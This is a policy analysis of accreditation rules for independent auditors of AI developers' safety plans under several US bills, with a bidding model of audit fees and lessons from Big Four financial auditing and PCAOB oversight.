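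In its procedures for suspending or ending a designation, the agency must consider false statements, poor documentation, conflicts of interest, failure to follow appropriate standards and lapses in cybersecurity. An auditor that loses its designation can still work in California, but it must be on the register once registration becomes compulsory.

The scheme will attract auditors only if developers want to hire them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a version of SB 813 that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an approved organisation's standards. Under the final law, a developer gets only evidence that a court may consider, which is a much weaker reason to pay for an audit.

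#### Connecticut's five places

Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations for a pilot programme, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, says the pilot will run for several years. The approved organisations will check AI models against standards for reducing risk and preventing harm. Companies that pass will be able to use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits.

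A cap makes sense for a small trial, because the department can watch five organisations closely. It would be harder to justify in a permanent scheme, where five mediocre organisations could apply early and keep out a better one for as long as they did nothing bad enough to lose their approval.

#### A federal licence

The FRONTIER Act's second tier, which covers adequacy assessments of very large developers, has the strictest rules. An applicant for an IVO licence would have to give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a detailed plan describing its methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would get developers to correct problems, its subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone doing the work.

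The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed reached acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Nobody could meet the second requirement if it were read literally, because an assessor has no power to make a developer remove the dangers it reports. The Under Secretary would probably have to interpret the requirement more loosely to license anyone.

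The bill also lists findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

- the IVO's plan was materially misleading, or the IVO seriously failed to follow it;
- a change compromised the IVO's independence from the industry;
- new technology made its methods obsolete;
- it failed to meet its obligations under the Act;
- a model it had verified was not in fact safe enough. The IVO could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer had failed to carry it out.

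An IVO could therefore lose all its clients at once after one bad mistake. This risk gives it a strong reason to be careful, but may also lead it to run and charge for unnecessary tests. The bill would protect licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection could reduce an IVO's insurance costs, which would help small organisations enter the market. Compliance auditors would not get the same protection.

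### Likely candidates and their conflicts of interest

No group of candidates already has all the skills needed for a safety plan audit, but an auditor could combine people from several groups. The table compares four likely groups.

| Candidate | What it does well | What it may lack | Likely conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firms | Testing controls and records; large teams; insurance | People who understand AI tests | Consulting for developers or selling their products |
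| Evaluation groups such as METR | Judging whether a test was any good | Staff numbers; experience of sampling a year's records | Earlier work for the same developer; staff who used to work there |
| Security and certification firms such as Schellman | Checking access rights, logs and the protection of model weights | Knowledge of dangerous capabilities | Helping to design the controls they later audit |
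| Specialist AI testing firms | Finding weaknesses in models and safeguards | Formal audit methods; income from other industries | Selling tests to developers |

Illinois and the House bill both bar a firm from doing a developer's compliance audit if either company has a financial interest in the other. An ordinary audit fee clearly does not count as a financial interest, but it is less clear whether other business dealings do. PwC announced in 2024 that it would become the first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies. If PwC still earns money from those sales, OpenAI would have to consider whether PwC has a financial interest in OpenAI. PwC could audit another developer without raising that question.

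California's AB 1405 is more detailed. Auditors may not assess work that they materially designed, developed or operated for the client. Suppose a safety plan promises an outside review of each risk report, and an evaluation group wrote last year's review. The group could not audit whether that review satisfied the plan. It could perhaps audit other parts of the plan, but the developer would need a second auditor for that review.

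The California rules also bar a firm from assigning someone to an audit if that person worked for the client during the previous 12 months and had a significant role in the matters under audit. This could be a serious problem, because many people who understand frontier safety testing learned to do it at one of a few developers. An engineer who leaves OpenAI in March could audit Anthropic in April, but would usually have to wait a year before auditing OpenAI. If the engineer still owned OpenAI shares, the wait could be longer.

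An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final text prohibits them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. The narrower rule makes it easier for audit firms to recruit young engineers who hope to join a developer later, but those engineers may be reluctant to upset a future employer.

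The House bill could exclude far more candidates, because it requires IVOs to be independent of the whole AI industry. If the Under Secretary took this to exclude any firm that advises AI companies, most large accounting firms would probably have to give up that business or not apply. The rule cannot exclude everyone who receives money from a developer, since developers would pay the IVOs' fees. The Under Secretary would have to decide which other income is acceptable, and a strict definition could easily halve the number of applicants.

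### Why lawmakers might require approval

A careful audit and a careless one can both conclude that the developer substantially complied with its plan. Suppose the careful audit costs $1.28 million, while a careless auditor accepts whatever records the developer provides, interviews two managers and does the job for $400,000. If nobody can tell the reports apart, the careful auditor will find it hard to charge $880,000 more.

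George Akerlof described this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers of used cars know which ones are faulty but buyers do not, so buyers will pay only what a car of average quality is worth. Owners of good cars think that price is too low, so they do not sell. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, which lowers the price again. Akerlof mentioned licensing as one way to reassure buyers, since it shows that a doctor or lawyer has reached a certain standard.

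In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland showed that a minimum standard is most likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality, higher prices deter few of them, better quality costs little extra, and poor service is worth very little. Safety plan audits meet most of these conditions. The law requires developers to buy them, so higher prices won't reduce demand much, and a careless audit may be worse than none because it gives the public false confidence. But better audits are expensive, since much of their quality comes from extra hours of skilled work.

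Audits also differ from used cars because the buyer, here the developer, may know that its auditor is careless and be content with that. The people who rely on the report are mostly outsiders who did not choose the auditor. Minimum standards could protect them, though a licence alone does not stop a capable auditor from being lenient with a client.

Some of the companies that face audits want accreditation too. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business groups opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they said auditors should have "appropriate certification", owe a duty of confidentiality and face legal consequences for negligence. Companies have good reason to ask this of people who will read their trade secrets. A certification rule would also postpone any audit requirement, because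 somebody would have to create the certification first.

### How approval can protect the people who already have it

Approved auditors benefit if new ones find it hard to qualify. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. Each member of a licensed profession can gain a lot from stricter entry rules, while each customer loses a little and may never notice. Leland also found that a profession that sets its own minimum standard often sets it too high.

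California's accountants have already gained some influence over the rules. In July 2026 the Assembly committee proposed that a new AI standards commission include someone representing "the accounting and auditing profession". The legislature later dropped the commission, but under CalMatters' text of AB 1405, licensed accountants count as meeting the bill's independence and reporting rules if they follow their own professional standards. The California Board of Accountancy, not the state's AI agency, would investigate complaints against them.

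This arrangement spares accountants the cost of a second set of independence rules, which is sensible because they already have detailed ones. It doesn't exclude anyone else, but a small evaluation group has to show that it meets each of the new rules, so it may spend more to do the same audit.

Requiring auditors to be approved is more dangerous when the law also requires developers to buy audits. In a voluntary market, a developer that values an audit at $1.5 million will refuse to pay $2 million, which limits what even a single auditor can charge. A developer covered by the Illinois law cannot refuse without breaking it. The Illinois penalty for skipping the audit might limit fees a little, because a developer could pay the penalty instead, but the House bill's daily penalties would soon exceed almost any fee.

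### What licensing has done to prices and quality

Most of the evidence comes from US states that license the same occupation differently. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared such states in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023) and found that licensing raised wages and reduced employment. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed services, which suggests they saw better quality, but this offset only about 80 percent of the increase in prices. After counting this benefit, they estimated that licensing destroyed about 12 percent of the total value that workers and customers got from an occupation.

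Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied a large online marketplace for home improvement in *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020). Where licensing rules were stricter, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied. Customers choosing a professional gave more weight to reviews than to whether the person had a licence.

These results may understate what a licence would achieve in auditing. A homeowner can see whether a new roof leaks and warn others in a review, but the users of a safety plan audit may never find out whether the auditor missed something. Reviews therefore cannot easily replace a minimum standard.

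Licensing has sometimes improved quality where mistakes are dangerous and customers can't easily judge the service. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that early twentieth-century laws requiring midwives to have a licence reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 percent. Early licensing rules kept out some midwives with very little training, so this finding supports a basic standard but not necessarily a demanding one.

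The closest comparison is the licensing of accountants. US states gradually raised the education required for a licence as a certified public accountant to 150 semester hours, which usually meant a fifth year of study. John Barrios found in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022) that fewer people entered the profession after the change. The rule discouraged strong candidates as well as weak ones, and accountants who qualified under it did no better on his measures of quality.

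An accreditor should therefore test applicants on the skills that an audit needs. For example, it could give them fictional records containing ten deviations from a safety plan and see how many they find. Requiring every lead auditor to have ten years of audit experience would be easier to administer, but it would exclude most people who understand AI evaluations, because their field is not much older than that.

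### A bidding example

The effect of entry rules on fees depends on how many eligible auditors remain. Suppose several auditors offer work of the same quality and bid against each other to audit a developer. Each auditor's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between $1 million and $3 million. The auditor with the lowest cost wins and can charge up to the second-lowest cost, because the auditor with that cost would undercut any higher price.

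The expected fee follows from a simple fact about random numbers. If *n* auditors' costs fall at random within the $2 million range, they divide it into *n* + 1 gaps that are equal on average. The lowest cost is one gap above $1 million and the second-lowest is two gaps above it, so, in millions of dollars,

expected fee = 1 + 4/(*n* + 1).

The winner's expected margin, the difference between its fee and its cost, is one gap, or 2/(*n* + 1).

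| Eligible bidders | Winner's expected cost | Winner's expected margin | Expected fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.67 million | $0.67 million | $2.33 million |
| 3 | $1.50 million | $0.50 million | $2.00 million |
| 4 | $1.40 million | $0.40 million | $1.80 million |
| 5 | $1.33 million | $0.33 million | $1.67 million |
| 8 | $1.22 million | $0.22 million | $1.44 million |

With one bidder, no rival limits the fee.

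Going from two bidders to eight saves the developer about $890,000, half from finding an auditor with lower costs and half from a smaller margin. Each additional bidder saves less than the one before. The third cuts the expected fee by about $333,000, and the eighth by only about $56,000.

Only auditors that can work for a particular developer count as bidders. If eight firms are approved but two advise the developer, one sells its products and another has no free staff that year, four remain. The expected fee is then $1.80 million, compared with $1.44 million if all eight could bid. In a scheme with five approved organisations, two conflicts of interest would leave three bidders and an expected fee of $2 million.

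Accreditation can raise the fee more by reducing the number of bidders than by adding to auditors' costs. In the example, if accreditation added $100,000 to every auditor's cost of doing the audit, the fee would rise by $100,000. If it also cut the field from eight bidders to four, the fee would rise by another $356,000.

Weaker competition in real bidding could push fees above those in the table. Last year's auditor already knows the developer and can probably work faster than a newcomer, so other firms may not bother to bid. Auditors that face each other in every competition may also learn not to undercut one another. A rule that excluded careless auditors would also raise the fee, because their costs are the lowest, but the developer would get a better audit.

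#### How many auditors could the work support?

Even if anyone could enter the market, it might support only a few auditors. Suppose eight developers each need one audit a year, and each auditor spends $500,000 a year to stay ready, for example by employing an AI specialist and maintaining secure computers. Auditors have to pay for this out of their margins.

With five auditors, the expected margin is $333,000 on each of the eight audits, or about $2.67 million in total. If they win equal shares of the work, each receives about $533,000, which just covers its $500,000. With six auditors, each would receive about $381,000, so one would probably leave. The market supports five auditors, so a cap of five like Connecticut's would not change the number.

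If accreditation added $200,000 a year to the cost of staying ready, the market could support four auditors instead of five, with margins of about $800,000 each. The expected fee would rise from $1.67 million to $1.80 million.

A strict limit on the number of auditors would produce much larger gains for those approved. If the government approved only two, each would earn margins of about $2.67 million a year and spend $500,000 of that on staying ready. The remaining $2.17 million would be *rent*, which is income above what is needed to keep an auditor in the market. They would earn it because rivals could not enter, and it would give both firms a reason to lobby against approving a third.

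### The case for competing licensed auditors

Some supporters of licensing expect it to create a competitive market. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments decide what results they want from AI companies and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

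Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a similar system he calls "private governance". AI Frontiers reports that he compares it to bank supervision, and that Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Supporters think that officials know too little about frontier AI to write good detailed rules, and that any they wrote would soon be outdated. They also think that private verifiers are closer to the technology, and that competition would give them a reason to keep improving.

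The argument is right that a licence need not limit the number of suppliers, since a government could license everyone who passes a fair test. The bidding example suggests that five or six licensed rivals would keep fees reasonably low. The proposal is more useful for adequacy assessments than for compliance audits, because there are many possible ways to judge whether a safeguard is strong enough, and competition could produce better ones. In a compliance audit, such as checking whether an approval came before a release, auditors should all get the same answer, so competition will mostly affect the price.

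But the system depends on having enough licensed firms, because competition makes the threat of losing a licence more believable as well as lowering the fee. If the government withdrew a licence from one of eight firms, the expected fee in the example would rise by about $56,000. If there were only two firms, withdrawing one licence would leave the other firm without a rival, and developers might have no auditor available while it was fully booked. Officials would hesitate to withdraw a licence in that case, even if the firm's work was poor.

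The government also needs a way to judge the results it is paying for. Catastrophes are so rare that ten years without one would reveal little about which verifier was best. Officials would have to assess the verifiers' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise the proposal assumes they lack. A separate problem, raised in AI Frontiers, is that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, so competition could reward the less demanding ones.

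The main supporters also have their own interests. Clark's company would be subject to the system, and Fathom sponsored SB 813. Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

### Ways to increase the number of auditors

#### Approval by specialty

A government could approve auditors for separate parts of the work, such as decision records, the security of model weights, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A small biosecurity group could then qualify for the part it understands without learning to test thousands of access permissions. The developer would need someone to combine the findings, and the specialists could miss a problem if each thought another was responsible for it. One lead auditor should therefore sign the whole report.

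#### Subcontracting

The U.S. House bill would let a licensed IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialist organisations. The IVO would remain fully responsible for the report, and the subcontractor would have to follow the same rules on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Subcontractors would not need their own licence, so assessments could draw on specialists who would never apply for one.

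Subcontracting adds skills to the market but not necessarily bidders. If two large firms hold the only licences, a developer still has only two bids to compare, however many specialists work for those firms. The specialists would also depend on the firms for work and might hesitate to compete with them later.

#### Provisional approval

So few frontier safety plans have been audited that a regulator requiring experience of such audits would approve almost nobody. It could instead give a promising newcomer a provisional licence for its first two audits, then repeat part of that work before granting full approval. The House bill would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, and these could be used to check a newcomer's work.

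The developer would have to spend time on both the audit and the repeat check, so it may refuse to hire a provisional auditor unless the government pays for the repeat check. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Anthropic has made a related proposal to fund new organisations that want to become evaluators, and has also proposed exploring a licensing system.

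#### Mutual recognition

States can accept each other's approvals. If California designated four organisations and Connecticut approved five, with two on both lists, mutual acceptance would create a pool of seven. The expected fee would fall to $1.50 million, from $1.80 million with California's four alone or $1.67 million with Connecticut's five. Fathom says the official evaluation of Connecticut's pilot will include recommendations on reciprocity with other states. The final text of SB 813 kept the proposed clause on accepting audits prepared under similar requirements.

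If states recognised each other's approvals of auditors, each would have to trust the others' standards. If one state approved every applicant, weak auditors could use its approval to work in all the others. An agreed minimum test would prevent this. Each state could also keep the power to suspend an auditor within its own borders.

#### Published fees

Neither Illinois nor the House bill requires an audit report to state the fee. Knowing what others had paid would help developers bargain, especially smaller ones that have never bought an audit. The report should also state how many hours the auditor worked, since a low fee may mean the auditor did very little.

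In a market with only three or four auditors, published prices could also help them keep fees high, because each would quickly see when another offered a discount. Publishing figures a year late, or as averages for developers of similar size, would reduce that risk. The House bill already provides for IVOs to report their sources of revenue to the Under Secretary, so the government could collect the figures with little extra work.

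#### A public auditor

A government could also set up its own auditor that works for a fixed price. If that price were $2 million in the bidding example, a private auditor with no rivals could charge no more than that. With two private bidders, the expected fee would fall from $2.33 million to about $1.92 million. With eight, it would fall by only about $5,000, because the fee would rarely reach $2 million even without the government auditor.

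A public auditor would therefore be most useful in the first few years, or when nearly every private firm has a conflict of interest with the developer. It would need enough staff, but government salaries may not attract engineers whom AI developers also want to hire. It should also be separate from the office that licenses private auditors, because otherwise that office would be regulating its own competitors.

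#### Yearly reports on the market

The FRONTIER Act would require GAO to report to Congress every year on the market for IVOs. GAO would count the licensed organisations, assess whether they had enough capacity, and look for barriers to entry and threats to their independence. The first report would be due a year after enactment, before any developer had to hire an IVO, so Congress would have some time to respond to a shortage.

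An early warning could be valuable, because the duty to hire an IVO starts a year after the first licence, even if that IVO can accept only one engagement. If no others had qualified by then, several developers could be competing for one organisation. Congress could avoid this by delaying the duty until at least three independent IVOs had licences and enough combined capacity for every developer.

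GAO's report would cover competition, but its recommendations would have to address only independence. The report would also leave out the auditors who carry out the yearly compliance audits, because they need no licence. To find out whether those audits were becoming too expensive, Congress would have to ask GAO to cover them too and to collect data on their fees.

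## Financial auditing: four large firms, their fees and their overseers

Hundreds of US accounting firms are approved to audit public companies, but a large multinational can rarely choose from more than three or four. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, audit nearly all of these multinationals. The law requires public companies to buy audits but does not cap the number of auditors, so the small number of bidders has some other cause.

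### From eight firms to four

In the 1980s eight firms dominated the audits of large companies. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) describes how they became four. In 1989 Ernst & Whinney merged with Arthur Young, and Deloitte Haskins & Sells merged with Touche Ross. Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand merged in 1998. Ernst & Young and KPMG also planned to merge, but withdrew after US and European competition authorities began studying the proposal.

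The fifth firm, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002. The US Department of Justice had indicted it for obstruction of justice over its work for Enron, and its partners, staff and clients left in large numbers. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Only 13 percent of its former public clients chose an auditor outside the Big Four.

Concentration depends heavily on client size. The table, from GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), shows the percentage of US public companies that the Big Four audited.

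| Client's annual revenue | 2002 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 44% | 22% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 90% | 71% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 95% | 92% |
| Over $1 billion | 98% | 98% |

At the end of 2024, the US firms of the Big Four audited companies that made up about 80 percent of the market value of listed public companies, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). This figure can't be compared directly with the older percentages, which are based on the number of companies.

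In Britain, the Big Four audited 97 of the 100 largest listed companies in May 2026. Among the next 250, midsize firms audited 43, up from nine a decade earlier. These counts come from the data company Adviser Rankings, as reported in Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Big Four richt zich in VK steeds meer op grootste beursfondsen* (2026). If the Big Four audited the other 207, their share of the 350 companies was about 87 percent. In 2019, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) put that share at 97 percent.

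### Why large companies have so few choices

#### Scale and global reach

A company with factories in 40 countries needs an auditor that can check all of them within a few weeks of the year's end. Partners told GAO that the need for this reach was a main reason for the mergers. Price Waterhouse, for example, had a network in South America and merged with Coopers & Lybrand, which had one in Europe. Larger firms could also spread the cost of new computer systems and training over more clients.

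The mergers left a wide gap between the Big Four and the other firms. In 2002 KPMG, the smallest of the Big Four in the United States, had $3.2 billion of US revenue, while Grant Thornton, the next largest firm, had $400 million. GAO simulated mergers among the smaller firms and found that the combined firms would still lack the resources to compete for many large clients.

#### Reputation

Investors and banks know the Big Four and hesitate to recommend anyone else. In GAO's 2003 survey, 88 percent of large companies said they would not consider a firm outside the Big Four, Covaleski reported in Accounting Today. Some British loan agreements required the borrower to use a Big Four auditor, until the Competition Commission, the CMA's predecessor, decided in 2013 to ban such clauses.

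Official labels can have a similar effect. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), moved Grant Thornton out of its most closely supervised tier in 2023, after the firm gave up many of its largest clients. Some prospective clients took the move as a judgement on the firm's ability, and Grant Thornton asked to return to the stricter tier (The Irish Times, *Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation*, 2026). The FRC has since reviewed the system and is expected to stop publishing formal tiers.

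#### Liability and capital

One failed audit of a giant company can lead to a lawsuit that a midsize firm could not survive. Many of the eight largest firms below the Big Four told GAO in 2003 that litigation and insurance costs made auditing such companies less attractive than other ways to grow. Partnerships also have difficulty raising money to expand because they cannot sell shares to the public.

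Fines have driven firms away too. Grant Thornton dropped more than 70 percent of its top British audit clients between 2016 and 2022, after penalties and legal cases over its work for companies such as the café chain Patisserie Valerie. It sold a stake to the private equity group Cinven in 2024 and is now rebuilding its business with such clients. Outside investors may give smaller firms the capital they need, but may also want quick profits. George Botic, a PCAOB board member, has asked for public comment on how private equity affects audit quality and independence, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

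#### Independence rules

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act prohibits auditors from selling some other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, appraisals and internal audit. Suppose Deloitte audits a bank, EY runs part of its internal audit and PwC values its assets. If the bank wants to replace Deloitte, KPMG is the only other large firm that can start without the bank first ending another contract.

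In GAO's later survey, 82 percent of the largest US companies said they had three or fewer choices of auditor, and almost 60 percent said that was not enough. Some avoided hiring one of the large firms for other work so that they could switch to it as their auditor.

### How far licensing is to blame

US states license accountants, and firms that audit public companies must also register with the PCAOB. In 2006, 434 registered US firms audited at least one public company. Licensing cannot explain why the Big Four audited 22 percent of the smallest companies and 98 percent of the largest, because auditors need the same approvals whatever the client's size.

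Over 70 percent of the smaller firms GAO surveyed said they were not seeking large public clients. GAO lists state licences among the barriers to growth, because a firm that expands across the country has to pay for licences in many states, but large companies mostly complained that smaller firms lacked staff and expertise.

Licensing may do more harm indirectly. Smaller firms cited difficulty finding staff more often than any other obstacle to expansion, and an extra year of compulsory education reduces the number of people who qualify. State rules also usually require licensed accountants to own most of an audit firm, which makes it harder to raise capital.

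The introduction of PCAOB registration affected small auditors much more than large ones, and it reduced the number of auditors while raising audit quality. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They had done worse work than those that stayed, and their former clients got better audits from their new auditors.

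### Whether concentration raised fees

Research that GAO reviewed in 2003 found that audit fees, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat or fell slightly after the first mergers, between 1989 and the mid-1990s. They began to rise in the late 1990s. GAO also built a model in which clients chose auditors purely on price. The model produced market shares close to the real ones, so a market with a few large firms could still be competitive.

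Audit fees had risen sharply by 2008. GAO analysed fees from 2000 to 2006 and concluded that factors other than market concentration appeared to explain the increase. Companies and auditors mostly blamed higher salaries and the extra work that new rules required, including section 404 audits of financial controls.

That conclusion has a weakness. Andersen collapsed in the same year that Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so nearly every large company lost a potential auditor and faced new audit requirements at about the same time. It is hard to tell from a national trend how much each change added to audit fees.

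British studies were less reassuring. The consultancy Oxera found in *Competition and Choice in the UK Audit Market* (2006) that higher concentration had led to higher fees. The Competition Commission concluded in 2013 that weak competition was likely to raise prices and lower quality for large companies. Companies found it hard to compare auditors and costly to switch, and many therefore kept the same one for decades. The CMA's 2019 study focused more on quality and the lack of choice, and found that the remedies adopted after 2013 had not gone far enough.

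Later researchers have compared different parts of the market in the same years, which helps to separate the effect of concentration from that of new rules:

- Wieteke Numan and Marleen Willekens, in *An Empirical Test of Spatial Competition in the Audit Market* (2012), found that US auditors charged more when they had a large lead over their closest rival in the client's industry.
- John Eshleman and Bradley Lawson, in *Audit Market Structure and Audit Pricing* (2017), found that fees were higher in US metropolitan areas where fewer firms had most of the work.
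- Joseph Gerakos and Chad Syverson, in *Competition in the Audit Market* (2015), estimated that losing one of the Big Four would cost US clients $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year in lost choice, before counting any increase in fees.

These findings conflict with GAO's less than they seem to. GAO studied why fees rose nationally, while Eshleman and Lawson studied why they were higher in some cities than in others. New rules could have caused most of the national increase even if a lack of competition also raised fees. Concentration probably raised fees somewhat, but nobody has reliably measured how much it added for the largest multinationals, because they choose from the same four firms everywhere.

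Evidence on how market concentration affects audit quality is also mixed. In *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* (2013), Jere Francis and colleagues studied 42 countries. Clients of the Big Four had more reliable accounts in countries where the four together had a larger market share, but less reliable accounts where one or two of the four dominated the others. Audit quality may therefore depend less on the number of large firms than on whether each has a rival of similar strength.

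### What governments have tried

#### Compulsory tendering

After the 2013 inquiry, Britain required its 350 largest listed companies to invite bids for their audit at least every ten years. The current auditor may bid again. The rule was meant to make companies compare offers, which many had not done in years.

Companies now change auditors more often, but the largest ones mostly move between the same four firms. In recent months easyJet moved to Deloitte, AstraZeneca to KPMG and NatWest to PwC. Bidding is expensive for a firm that expects to lose, which is partly why Grant Thornton announced in 2018 that it would stop bidding for audits of the 350 largest companies.

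Tendering may have helped more among smaller listed companies. BDO audited two of the 250 companies below the top 100 in 2016 and now audits 24. But this growth also came from the FRC encouraging midsize firms to expand and the Big Four increasingly concentrating on the largest clients. These changes make it hard to tell how tendering affected fees or quality.

#### Rotation of firms

Since 2016, the European Union has limited how long a firm can audit the same large company, and Britain has kept the rule. The basic limit is ten years, which countries may extend to 20 if the company puts the audit out to tender. A new firm may notice mistakes that the old one had come to accept, but it has to learn how the company works.

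Italy has required auditor rotation since 1975. Mara Cameran and colleagues studied the results in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015). New auditors charged less in their first year although they worked more hours, then raised their fees. The quality of the accounts was lower in the first three years after a change than later.

Gerakos and Syverson estimated that rotation every ten years would cost US companies about $2.7 billion a year, mainly because they would have to give up an auditor they preferred. Rotation also removes a bidder, since the outgoing firm cannot compete. If one of the other three large firms has a conflict of interest, only two can bid. In the earlier bidding example, going from three bidders to two raised the expected fee from $2.00 million to $2.33 million.

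#### Joint audits in France

France requires companies that publish group accounts to appoint two audit firms, which divide the work, review each other's share and sign one opinion. A smaller firm can therefore gain experience auditing a very large company without auditing all of it. Mazars, a French firm, grew large partly by working alongside Big Four firms.

French companies appear to pay more as a result. *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?* (Paul André and colleagues, 2016) compared them with British and Italian companies and found higher fees in France, but no better quality on its measure. Denmark stopped requiring joint audits in 2005, and *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Cédric Lesage and colleagues, 2017) found that joint audits there had cost more without producing better accounts.

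*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (2014), by Mingcherng Deng and colleagues, uses a theoretical model to show that pairing a large firm with a less capable one can reduce audit quality, because each auditor can leave difficult work to the other. Joint audits can bring smaller firms into the market, but the client bears the cost.

#### Shared audits in Britain

In 2019 the CMA recommended that most of the 350 largest companies have joint audits that include at least one firm from outside the Big Four. The government preferred a cheaper version called a managed shared audit. One firm would audit the group and remain responsible for the opinion, while a smaller firm audited a meaningful share of the group's subsidiaries. Companies could avoid this by choosing a smaller firm as their only auditor.

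The plan for compulsory shared audits needed new legislation, but the government scrapped its audit reform bill in January 2026 to avoid new costs for companies (City AM's *Regulator unveils major overhaul to its audit supervision*). There is therefore no evidence of how the plan would have affected fees, market entry or quality.

#### Limits on consulting

Consulting grew from 11 percent of the large US firms' revenue in 1975 to 45 percent in 1998, according to GAO. Critics worried that an auditor would overlook bad accounting to keep a lucrative consulting contract. The SEC tightened its rules in 2001, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act went further. By 2003 three of the Big Four had sold all or part of their consulting businesses, though they later built new ones. In Britain, the FRC has had the Big Four run their audit practices separately from their other businesses.

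Researchers disagreed about how much harm consulting had done. In 2002, Frankel and colleagues found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that paid their auditor more for other services. That same year, DeFond and colleagues found that such payments did not make auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail.

Limits on consulting do not attract new audit firms, and they can reduce the number of eligible bidders. If a government forced the large firms to give up consulting entirely, more of them could bid for each audit, but they might struggle to pay for the specialists their auditors now borrow from the consulting side.

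### The PCAOB

Before 2002, large US audit firms reviewed one another. Deloitte examined Andersen's quality controls and gave them a favourable report around the time of Enron's collapse. Congress then created the PCAOB, a nonprofit supervised by the SEC. It registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes firms that break the rules.

#### Registration

The PCAOB can exclude a firm from the market by revoking its registration. In November 2026 it moved to do this to 97 firms, the largest mass revocation in its history (O'Bannon 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*).

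But registration does not guarantee competent work. BF Borgers, a Colorado firm, was registered and had enough clients for the PCAOB to inspect it every year. In May 2024 the SEC shut down its public company practice, alleging that it had failed to follow PCAOB standards in audits behind more than 1,500 filings.

#### Inspections and deficiency rates

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers and interview the team. In 2024 they visited 171 firms and examined parts of more than 800 audits. They choose most audits based on risk and some at random, and the firm has no say.

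The main result is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion. Such a lack of evidence does not mean that the client's accounts were wrong. The table gives the rates for the six largest US firms, taken from the PCAOB and from *Big four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
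|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four's combined audit deficiency rate rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). It fell to 8 percent in 2025. Bramwell (2026) reports continued improvement across a broad range of firms that year in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*.

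The firms may well have improved. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But the rates also depend on which audits inspectors choose and how strictly they judge them, so changes in the inspections could explain part of a fall.

The table also shows that the Big Four's closest rivals had deficiency rates about four times as high in 2025. The comparison is rough because the PCAOB inspected only 29 of BDO's audits and 27 of Grant Thornton's, and chose most of them for their risk. Still, policies that try to weaken the Big Four by quickly moving clients to smaller firms could increase competition and lower audit quality at the same time.

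The best evidence that inspections help comes from abroad, where some countries let the PCAOB inspect their auditors of US-listed companies and others refused. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared the two groups and found that auditors who could face an inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls.

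Firms have a strong reason to find out which audits inspectors will choose. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of planned inspections. Its partners used the lists to improve working papers before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019.

#### Funding and politics

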